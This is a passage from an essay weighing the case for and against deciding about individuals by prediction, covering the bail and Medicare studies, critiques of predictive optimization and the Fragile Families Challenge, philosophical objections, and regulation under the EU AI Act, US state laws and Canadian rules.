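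Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them later break parole. A forecaster who sees only the records has no reason to treat the men differently, so gives each the same probability of breaking parole, *p*. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 for a man who breaks parole and 0 for one who doesn't.

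Brier score = 0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The score is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3. The best prediction is therefore the rate at which such men break parole, and the obvious way to estimate it is to count past cases. A specialist with the same records can match that score but beat it only by luck.

Most specialists fall short of it, partly because they are inconsistent. If a specialist gives half of these men a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, for no good reason, the average prediction is still 0.3 but the Brier score worsens to 0.25. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. In one of their examples, two underwriters at an insurance company who priced the same case independently typically differed by 55%, though executives had expected about 10%. A formula removes noise because it always gives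 the same answer for the same facts, but it also repeats any mistake it contains in every case.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Meehl's evidence came mostly from psychology and medicine. In the 2010s a group of economists extended the argument to public policy. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two people deciding what to do about rain. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is considering taking an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely rain is, since the umbrella won't affect it.

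In symbols, let *X* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The first part is the value of the action given the outcome. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, for example, so working out this part requires a prediction of *Y*. The second part depends on how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal question. For umbrellas it is zero, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that economists had concentrated on problems like the rain dance and neglected many problems like the umbrella, such as choosing which restaurants to inspect.

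Their example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year endures the pain of surgery for little benefit. Of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 facts from their earlier insurance claims, and ranked the remaining third by risk. Among the riskiest 1%, about 44% died in that period.

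If Medicare gave the operations planned for the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead, it would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, almost four for each futile operation avoided. If it reassigned only the riskiest 1%, it would postpone surgery for about 1.5 such people per futile operation avoided. As with the fraud threshold, someone has to decide how many postponements are acceptable.

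### The New York bail study

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to base the decision on what they predict the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether a model could do this better. They used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the model on each defendant's age, current charge and past record, but not race. It predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so "crime" in its headline results means missed court dates.

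Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. The researchers partly got around it by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how all 90 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge did.

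To estimate the gain for the whole city, the researchers also had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They based this on the behavior of released defendants with similar records. Their estimate could be wrong if judges had seen something worrying in court that the records left out, so the comparison between judges is stronger evidence.

In the simulation, the model ranks all defendants by risk, and the city jails those with the highest predicted risk first. If the city jails as many people as the judges did, "crime" falls by up to 24.7%. If it holds "crime" at the same level, it can jail up to 41.9% fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues also examined other outcomes judges might care about, and found that violent crime would fall too and that the city could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

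The gains are so large because judges often rank defendants badly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that judges jailed about 10% of the defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of some groups whose risk of failure was as high as 80%. This may not apply to every judge, but Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

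All of these gains come from simulations in which the model makes every decision. Real judges can ignore its advice, and a later section describes what happened when courts adopted such tools.

### Correcting a program and correcting a person

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, also worked on two well-known studies of racial bias. Mullainathan (2019) compares them in a New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs, half of them under distinctively Black names. CVs with white names received 50% more calls for interview. The work took months of faxing CVs and setting up voicemail numbers, and the result did not show which employers were discriminating, so nobody knew whom to correct.

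His other study examined the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. The researchers could analyze data on hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results by race. They found that removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype.

The health study is good evidence that a fix can be easy, but the researchers had the data and the manufacturer wanted to cooperate. An owner whose real aim was to cut costs would have had little reason to accept the correction.

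Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, turn this comparison into a legal argument. An employer accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why it rejected an applicant. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about the applicant and see whether the result changes, and can also check what outcome the designers chose to predict and what data they used. If women receive fewer offers than men, these checks help show whether the gap comes from the chosen outcome, the data or differences that existed before anyone applied. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but they think investigators don't need to, because they can run the algorithm.

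One of their examples goes against the usual advice to hide race from a model. Suppose biased teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race. A model can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it, only if it has information about race. Yet anti-discrimination law often tries to keep race out of such decisions.

This depends on developers keeping their training data and records, and on someone having the power to examine them. Mullainathan wants a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States had no proper regulation of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. Algorithms can be easier to correct than people, but the argument does not establish how often outsiders get the access they would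 need.

### The cost of not using a good prediction

Not using a prediction that would improve a decision also harms people, though they are hard to identify. Ludwig and colleagues try to measure this harm. American safety inspectors choose which workplaces to visit partly by counting recent injuries. By one estimate, choosing sites with a model that predicted injuries better could have prevented at least 15,934 serious injuries. In emergency departments, doctors send some low-risk patients for heart tests and fail to send some high-risk ones. Ranking patients by risk more accurately and setting a stricter threshold for testing could reduce testing of Medicare patients by 34.7% with no overall loss of welfare. Part of that reduction comes from the stricter threshold, which doctors could adopt without a model.

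Ludwig and colleagues assume that New York judges who use a model for bail decisions would jail 1,000 fewer people a year. The average stay in the city's main jail is 115 days, at $1,500 a day. They count only 20% of that cost as savings, since most of a jail's costs continue when a cell is empty. The city would then save $34.5 million a year, and the tool would cost about $4 million to build. Even the 20% may be too high, because the jail's staffing has hardly changed as its population has fallen. But if the city does jail 1,000 fewer people, it would recover the cost of building the tool within a year as long as it saves more than about 2.3% of the cost of their stays. The assumption about judges therefore matters far more than the one about jail costs.

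Ludwig and colleagues chose these favourable examples, and Ludwig's research centre helped build New York's current bail tool. They limit their claim to carefully designed algorithms and say it is too early to conclude that algorithms are better value than other policies on average. They want governments to test many more algorithms.

British politicians have made a similar complaint about fraud. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, published *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* on March 27, 2026. Fraud and error cost the taxpayer £55–81 billion a year, and the government says data analytics could save up to £6 billion of that. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026), the committee doubts that all public bodies are equipped to achieve such savings, and blames old technology and weak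 digital leadership. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said government "has a lot of data, but no information".

The committee also objects to the legal ban on individual profiling, which prevents officials from using the fact that someone is a known fraudster as an indicator in future fraud checks. It wants the Public Sector Fraud Authority to review the legislation. It also wants departments to be more open, since the government's public register of algorithms had only 125 entries, 11 of which mentioned fraud.

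The £6 billion is an upper limit, and is only 7–11% of the estimated loss. "Data analytics" also covers more than prediction, so some of the money could come from matching records between departments, which needs no learned model.

### Judging a system by what it replaces

On this view, overseers should compare a system with the decisions it would replace, because no perfect alternative exists. Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM, in *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, that when an algorithm turns out to be biased, people should worry even more about the human decisions being made now. Ludwig and colleagues write that human judgement is usually "such a low bar that it is easy for algorithms to soar over it".

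Before automating fraud checks, an agency that took this seriously would have to measure how many honest people its caseworkers investigate and how much fraud they miss, and then test the model on similar claims. Few organisations know their own staff's error rates. After launch, the agency would log every case in which an employee overruled the model and count how often each was right, as Meehl proposed.

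Amsterdam's welfare model would have failed such a test, since its pilot mostly increased investigations. The alternative to a model may also be better than unaided judgement. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model for predicting police misconduct that did only modestly better than counting each officer's past incidents, which is cheaper and much easier to explain.

### What the case assumes

Meehl's result applies when a question has a few clear answers and someone has put the relevant facts into a form a machine can read. What the system predicts also has to be close to what the decision-maker cares about. Health costs, for example, are not a close measure of health need.

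Predictions also work only if the future resembles the past. Recht points out that technology companies retrain their models constantly, while medical risk assessments can go unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years. Building and retraining a model both cost money. New York can spread $4 million over thousands of defendants, but a small town has too few to do the same unless a model built elsewhere also works there.

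The umbrella comparison works only if a suitable action is available once the prediction is made. Jail does prevent a defendant from missing court. But a college that knows which students are likely to drop out still has to find something that helps them stay, which is a question about cause and effect, like whether a rain dance brings rain.

Finally, the case depends on judging decisions by their average results. This is a natural standard for a government that handles thousands of cases. Recht objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no such average captures, and that the person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average.

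## The case against deciding by predicting what individuals will do

Wang and colleagues judge a predictive model against its developer's promises, while people who want to use predictions more widely compare it with the person it would replace. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they find that developers usually promise accuracy, fairness and lower costs, and argue that systems that predict individuals' futures tend to fall short on all three, for reasons that recur in settings as different as courts and colleges. Other critics think it is wrong to decide people's futures this way even when the predictions are good.

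### What counts as predictive optimization

A system counts as predictive optimization only if it uses machine learning, it predicts a future outcome, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about an individual. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, so that the college can admit those with the best prospects, qualifies. Admitting everyone above a certain test score does not, because it uses no machine learning. A model that imitates past admissions officers doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't predict a future event, nor does a model that ranks whole high schools, because it isn't used to make decisions about individuals.

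Wang and colleagues single out predictive optimization because its policy is whatever formula best predicts the chosen outcome. Nobody has to defend what is in that formula, as someone proposing a test-score rule would have to do.

To find real examples, they read 387 news articles, research papers, reports and web pages, including the top 100 New York Times results for "algorithm". They found 47 possible cases and chose eight that seriously affected people and were widespread, still in use and documented well enough to criticise.

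| System | What it is meant to predict | What it is trained to predict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest or a missed court date | Release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated reports | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | A measure that varies by job | Whom to interview or hire |
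| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, e.g. enrolment next autumn | Whom to offer help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was judged high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum Impact Pro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

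### The seven criticisms

*AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary for general readers, explains that the researchers chose their seven criticisms after reading more than 100 papers on the failings of such systems.

**Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.** Facebook's system can lead police to visit someone it rates as suicidal. People with untreated mental illness are 16 times more likely to be killed in encounters with the police, so even a correct prediction can put someone in danger. Facebook could choose a safer response, but it can't learn from its model which response works. That takes experiments, which are slow and expensive, and much of the appeal of these systems is that they run cheaply on existing data.

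Wang and colleagues make the same objection to the proposal to reallocate hip and knee replacements by predicted risk of death. The proposal assumes that all patients with the same risk would benefit equally, and it doesn't involve asking them whether they would take the chance. They concede their objection is weaker if the model only screens out the riskiest 1%.

**The target is a poor stand-in for the goal.** HireVue's measures of job performance include sales figures for sales staff, whether flight attendants stay for a year, and client ratings for tutors. An employer that hires by predicted sales may end up with people who sell well but are unbearable to work with. A better measure would narrow the gap between the target and the goal, but some gap will always remain. Managers who promote people based on the same figures have the same problem.

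**The training data come from a different setting.** Upstart has the selective labels problem common to lenders, who see repayment only from the people they lent to. It also acknowledges that its models may not stay accurate in a bad economy. Developers can reduce the mismatch between settings. EAB Navigate, for example, trains a separate model for each college, and Wang and colleagues accept that this solves part of the problem.

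**Lives are hard to predict.** COMPAS has access to 137 facts about a defendant, but a simple formula that uses two facts predicts almost as well, and so do people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. These results are a good reason not to buy COMPAS but a weaker reason to stop predicting, since Meehl would have taken them as an argument for the two-fact formula.

**Errors fall unequally on different groups.** At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, EAB Navigate labelled Black women high-risk 2.8 times as often as it did white women, and Black men 3.9 times as often as white men. A high-risk label is meant to get students help, but some colleges have pushed students out of science and maths and into subjects with lower dropout rates.

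Better data can't remove all such differences. Suppose a college has two groups of 1,000 students, and 500 of the first group and 200 of the second will drop out. In each group, a model flags 80% of the future dropouts, and 80% of its flags are correct. It flags 500 students in the first group, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who would have stayed. In the second group it flags 200, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of those who would have stayed. While the dropout rates differ, no imperfect model or human adviser can equalise all three measures, because the same arithmetic applies to both. Wang and colleagues answer that people can argue about fairness as they decide, whereas a model applies one definition to everybody.

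**People can't effectively contest the result.** A technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to miscalculate some families' risk scores, and the families couldn't challenge the error because they didn't know about it. Wang and colleagues argue that proper explanations and appeals would cost enough to undercut the promised savings. That is plausible for a model with thousands of inputs, but they don't measure the cost, and a short formula would cost much less to explain.

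**People adapt to the measure.** COMPAS's questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". The better-looking answer is easy to guess, and the developer acknowledges that some people may fake their answers. A court could use only facts that are hard to fake, such as past convictions, but a defendant cannot change those.

### How predictable lives are

The criticism that lives are hard to predict matters most, because no redesign can fix the problem if the information doesn't exist. The best test of this criticism is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how the same families would fare (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

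The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Its researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, and visited the children's homes. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family was evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers kept some of the answers hidden until the end.

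They scored each set of predictions like this:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

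A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to miss the same cases, such as children with unusually high or low grades and families who were evicted.

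A low score doesn't make a prediction useless, though. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, and a model flags a tenth of all families, of whom 20% will be evicted. Its R² is only about 0.04, yet the families it flags are more than four times as likely to be evicted as the rest. A charity with a little money for rent support would find that list useful. A landlord who used it to refuse tenants would turn away four families who would have kept their homes for every one that would have been evicted.

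Salganik and colleagues stress that they tested six outcomes in one dataset, without genetic or geographic information. AI has improved a lot since the contest took place in 2017, but better software can't recover facts that the survey never recorded. In 2024 a team led by Ian Lundberg, who also worked on the challenge, reported on interviews with 40 of the families and concluded that many life outcomes should be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

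Other outcomes look more predictable. Researchers in Denmark built a model called life2vec, which processes a person's health and work records as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. It predicted early deaths considerably better than the methods they compared it with. Death often follows illnesses that are already in the records, so it is presumably easier to predict than a lost job. The newer work therefore suggests that predictability has to be tested separately for each outcome, but it doesn't overturn the challenge's result.

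### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the organisations that use their systems should have to show how they avoid each of the seven flaws, and drop the proposal if they can't. At present, campaigners have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues provide a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each flaw, which campaigners can put to developers and developers can use to check their own work. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

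How much a developer has to prove depends on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements has little to justify. The standard is higher for governments than for companies, and higher for burdens such as detention than for opportunities such as a university place. It is also higher when people can't avoid the decision by going elsewhere. A flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

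Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, or 56 findings in total. In the 2023 draft, 22 of these rest on concrete evidence about the system itself, and 12 of those 22 concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, the two systems outsiders have studied most. The other 34, including all seven for Velogica, rely on evidence about similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis. Wang and colleagues blame secrecy for much of the lack of concrete evidence, and they're probably right. Secrecy is a good reason to make developers answer questions, but it doesn't show that their systems have the flaws.

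The study also doesn't compare the eight systems with the people they replaced. A system that falls short of what its developer promised can still make better decisions than those people did.

One replacement Wang and colleagues suggest is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Choosing by lottery acknowledges how little anyone can predict, though they wouldn't use it to set bail. They also suggest using simple categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave them first to groups such as health workers and older people. A model could have ranked everyone by risk of death, but the public could understand and debate the categories. Putting health workers first could also reward them for the risks they had taken, which a prediction of deaths would ignore.

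Categories are often crude, nobody may check whether they work, and well-organised groups can lobby their way into them. Many also contain a prediction. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each teenager's accident risk. Families can no longer plan, and some move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores. This is a convincing argument against the model, but the age limit also relies on prediction, because it treats careful 15-year-olds as dangerous based on what other 15-year-olds do. The limit's advantages are that everyone knows it in advance and eventually reaches it.

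### Véliz on prediction and power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", an objection that better accuracy would only strengthen. She calls this the one essential lesson of her book *Prophecy*, as quoted in The Philosopher's review, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026).

Véliz starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future, so a prediction can't be a fact. In a podcast interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she says that many predictions are veiled commands. For example, "It will rain" means "take your umbrella". The forecast doesn't affect the rain, but predictions about people can change what they do or how others treat them. In another conversation, Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), she gives the example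 of a job applicant whom software rates as unemployable. Other employers use similar software, so nobody hires him, and the vendor counts this as a successful prediction.

Prediction also gives organisations a reason to watch people. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Véliz writes that there would be less interest in surveillance if nobody were trying to predict people's lives.

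Véliz argues in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that accurate predictions about people are a bad sign. Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose whereabouts are easy to predict because the jailer decides them. She concludes that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they do. This goes too far, since life2vec improved predictions of death without causing any deaths.

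Her example of British legal insurance is more persuasive. An insurer may pay for a case only if it has at least a 51% chance of success. Even if every estimate is correct, people with a 40% chance get no help from their insurer, and a company that wants to avoid being sued only has to make its victims slightly more likely to lose than to win. The harm comes from using the prediction to decide who can seek justice.

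Véliz also argues that nobody can contest a prediction, because it can't be verified when the decision is made. For bail, she would prefer decisions based on evidence and clear criteria. But bail law requires judges to assess what a defendant will do if released, so a court that gave up its algorithm would still be predicting. To remove prediction altogether, legislators would have to change that requirement.

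Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, finds the attack on prediction too sweeping, and says that people trying to stop a war or save a species have to care about what may happen. Véliz does accept some predictions. She checks her weather app every day and praises AI that predicts how molecules will interact, because scientists then test the results. She mainly criticizes predictions about people, but some of those are hard to object to. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient is likely to deteriorate will try to prevent it.

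### Whether a statistic is reason enough

Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. Hank is one of the 100, and nobody knows anything else about what he did. There is a 99% chance that he took part, yet most scholars think a court should not convict him. Suppose instead that a witness who is right 95% of the time says that Hank joined in. Most people would accept a conviction, even though the risk of error is higher.

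In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, Holm (2023) argues that lenders and public agencies should respect the same distinction. If a bank's rule is to lend to people who will repay, it needs a justified belief about whether this applicant will repay. A score of 9 out of 10 means that nine in ten people with similar records repaid. Holm argues that this information about other people can't by itself justify a belief about the applicant. The bank therefore shouldn't decide on the score alone, though it may use the score alongside other evidence.

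One explanation for the difference is that the witness's statement depends on what Hank did. If he had stood aside, the witness would probably have said so, but the figure of 99 in 100 would be the same. Another explanation, from Jorgensen (2021) in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, is that before harming someone, we should have confidence that a little new information wouldn't easily upset. The statistical case against Hank doesn't meet that standard, because a single photograph of him in a corner of the yard would destroy it.

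The obvious objection is that this standard produces more mistakes. Courts that relied on such witnesses would be wrong in five cases out of 100, compared with one in 100 for courts that convicted on evidence like the yard's. Holm cites David Enoch and colleagues, who find it "utterly implausible" to give up accuracy for a standard of knowledge. Holm replies that punishment, blame and decisions about who gets loans or care are not only about minimising errors.

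His argument is more convincing for punishment than for loans, because a witness or a camera could show what Hank did, but nobody can yet observe whether a borrower will repay. A loan officer who rejects the score and goes by experience is also relying on how earlier borrowers behaved, usually with worse records than the score uses.

Some software also provides more evidence about the individual than the prison yard example does. A scan for diabetic eye disease shows the patient's own retina, and the disease causes the marks on it. Holm nevertheless counts the scan as purely statistical, because the software compares the patient's retina with other people's. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, argue that some probabilities computed by software are more than bare statistical evidence.

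Jorgensen thinks the state can use statistics and still treat people as individuals, as long as it doesn't impose extra burdens on some people because of what others have done. In her view, the police and courts may use a prediction only if people can know which facts count against them and can deliberately avoid those facts. Any burdens people can't avoid must be fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. These conditions exclude facts that people didn't choose, such as growing up poor, and so rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and the policing of street crime. She thinks such tools might still be justified against white-collar crime. Her conditions are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' warning about people adapting to the measure, because the facts that people can most easily control are often the easiest to manipulate.

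## The case for regulated use and the case for public control of objectives

Most governments that have passed laws on predictive systems let organisations predict what individuals will do, but regulate how they do so. Under such rules, an agency may use a model to check for fraud if the agency has tested and documented it, keeps records of its output and has put a competent person in charge of it.

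Others accept prediction but think these rules miss the main issue, which is what organisations use it to achieve. In the fraud example, an agency could keep perfect records and still decide, without asking anybody, that catching one fraud is worth nine wrongful investigations. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at the University of Oxford, argues that the people a system affects should help make that choice.

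### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has written the most detailed rules for regulated use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime. It allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. High-risk systems include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers, and safety components in transport. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The law adds no new requirements for other systems.

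The EU's ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based entirely on profiling or personality traits, so a tool that also uses evidence about what someone has done can still be legal. The EU has accepted the argument against using statistics about other people to decide someone's future there, but it has chosen to supervise prediction in lending, hiring and benefits.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check the training data for gaps and bias, and write technical documentation. The software must log events automatically so that people can later reconstruct what happened. The developer must tell buyers how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail. For most stand-alone systems, the developer certifies its own compliance, with no outside inspection before the product goes on sale.

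An organisation that uses the system must follow its instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also carry out an impact assessment before first use, stating who could be harmed and what the organisation would do about it. A person who receives a significant adverse decision can ask how the system was used in making it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

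Such duties could have helped in Rotterdam, where the welfare model used caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. If the city had been required to document its data, it would at least have had to explain why it used those remarks. Amsterdam did much of this work voluntarily, and its bias tests and live pilot gave it the evidence to drop a bad model. But the Act sets no limit on how many honest people a city may investigate for each fraud it finds.

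### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They must be free to ignore or reverse the output in any particular case, and able to halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

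The measures have to suit the risk and the setting, so the article doesn't set how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day or how many mistakes they must catch. A developer can build an override button, but the employer determines whether a caseworker has time to read the file before using it. The employer must give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

A safe state is also easier to define for a machine than for a welfare office. A surgical robot can stop moving, but a benefits agency that halts the model sorting its claims still has to decide whether to pay everybody, pay nobody or check each claim by hand.

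### Why the EU postponed these duties

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. As Pala (2026) reports, the EU adopted an amendment on June 29 that delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

Companies and national governments had said that neither businesses nor regulators were ready. The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general language into specific tests were also late. A company told to make its system "appropriately" accurate has good reason to want to know how inspectors will judge its accuracy.

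The amendment did keep one useful safeguard. The Brussels Times reported that negotiators restored the duty for developers to register a system in an EU database even if they decide it is exempt from the high-risk rules. Otherwise, outsiders would have had no easy way to find out that a developer had exempted its own system.

Critics object to the delay for different reasons. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the requirements without fixing them. If so, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. Digital rights campaigners object that people will go without protection for longer. More than 100 groups condemned the European Commission's wider package of changes in November 2025.

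The campaigners have another reason to worry about delay. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so each month of delay lets more systems enter the market under the old rules. Delay also postpones any evidence on whether the duties improve decisions, which neither side yet has.

### Colorado, California and Canada

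Colorado passed the first broad American law of this type in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Companies would have had to carry out yearly impact assessments, tell people why a system had counted against them and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that Colorado replaced the law in May, so the original duties never took effect.

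California used its privacy regulator instead. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must warn people before using automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to give them a job, a loan or a home. People can ask how the technology reached the result and, in many cases, opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the power to change the decision.

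These rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to decide differently. This gives companies a reason to employ such reviewers, but also to claim that hurried reviewers meet these conditions.

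Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments and not to companies. A department answers a long questionnaire about its planned system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under. At the two lower levels, the software may make the decision alone. At the two higher levels, where a decision could have lasting effects on someone's rights, health or livelihood, a human must make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment and give people an explanation and a way to challenge the result.

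Publishing information doesn't guarantee that anyone can act on it. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish "procedural visibility", which lets a government see what systems it runs, from "public contestability", which lets a person learn of a system's role, challenge the decision and get it corrected. They studied 49 documents on AI from 19 American states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina has working rules for tracking its own systems, but its AI-specific provisions for challenging them are still only advisory. Its guidance tells agencies to notify people affected by AI but states that it creates no enforceable right.

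American federal policy has moved in the same direction. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, a 2024 memorandum directed agencies to give people notice, an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept human oversight and the appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out. A right of appeal is much less useful to people who don't know that a model was involved.

### Kasy's case for public control

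Kasy made his argument in the 2025 book *The Means of Prediction* and later summarised it in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). The summary starts from a textbook definition of an AI system as one that takes in data and chooses actions that maximise a measurable reward. Somebody has to pick that reward, and Kasy thinks disputes over harm are typically about this choice. Public debate usually treats harm instead as an engineering failure, as if the system had missed its target or measured it badly.

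One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. Better data would make the software more accurate, which would leave applicants who support unions worse off. An auditor could confirm that the employer had documented everything and that the predictions were equally accurate for men and women, without addressing people's objection to screening out union supporters.

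Those who choose the objective, he argues, are those who control the "means of prediction": data, computing power, expertise and energy. For large language models, he explains the concentration of control with a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*L* is the model's average prediction error, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Doubling *N* shrinks the second term by only about 21%, and doubling *D* shrinks the third by about 18%. Since each improvement costs more than the last, only a few very rich companies can afford to compete.

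This part of the argument does not apply well to the systems used in everyday decisions. An ordinary laptop could train a model like Rotterdam's, with its 500 small decision trees. But only the city had records on its claimants and the legal power to investigate them. Kasy accepts that data about individuals matter most in contested uses, and he argues separately that people can't protect themselves by controlling their own data.

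### Why individual data rights may not be enough

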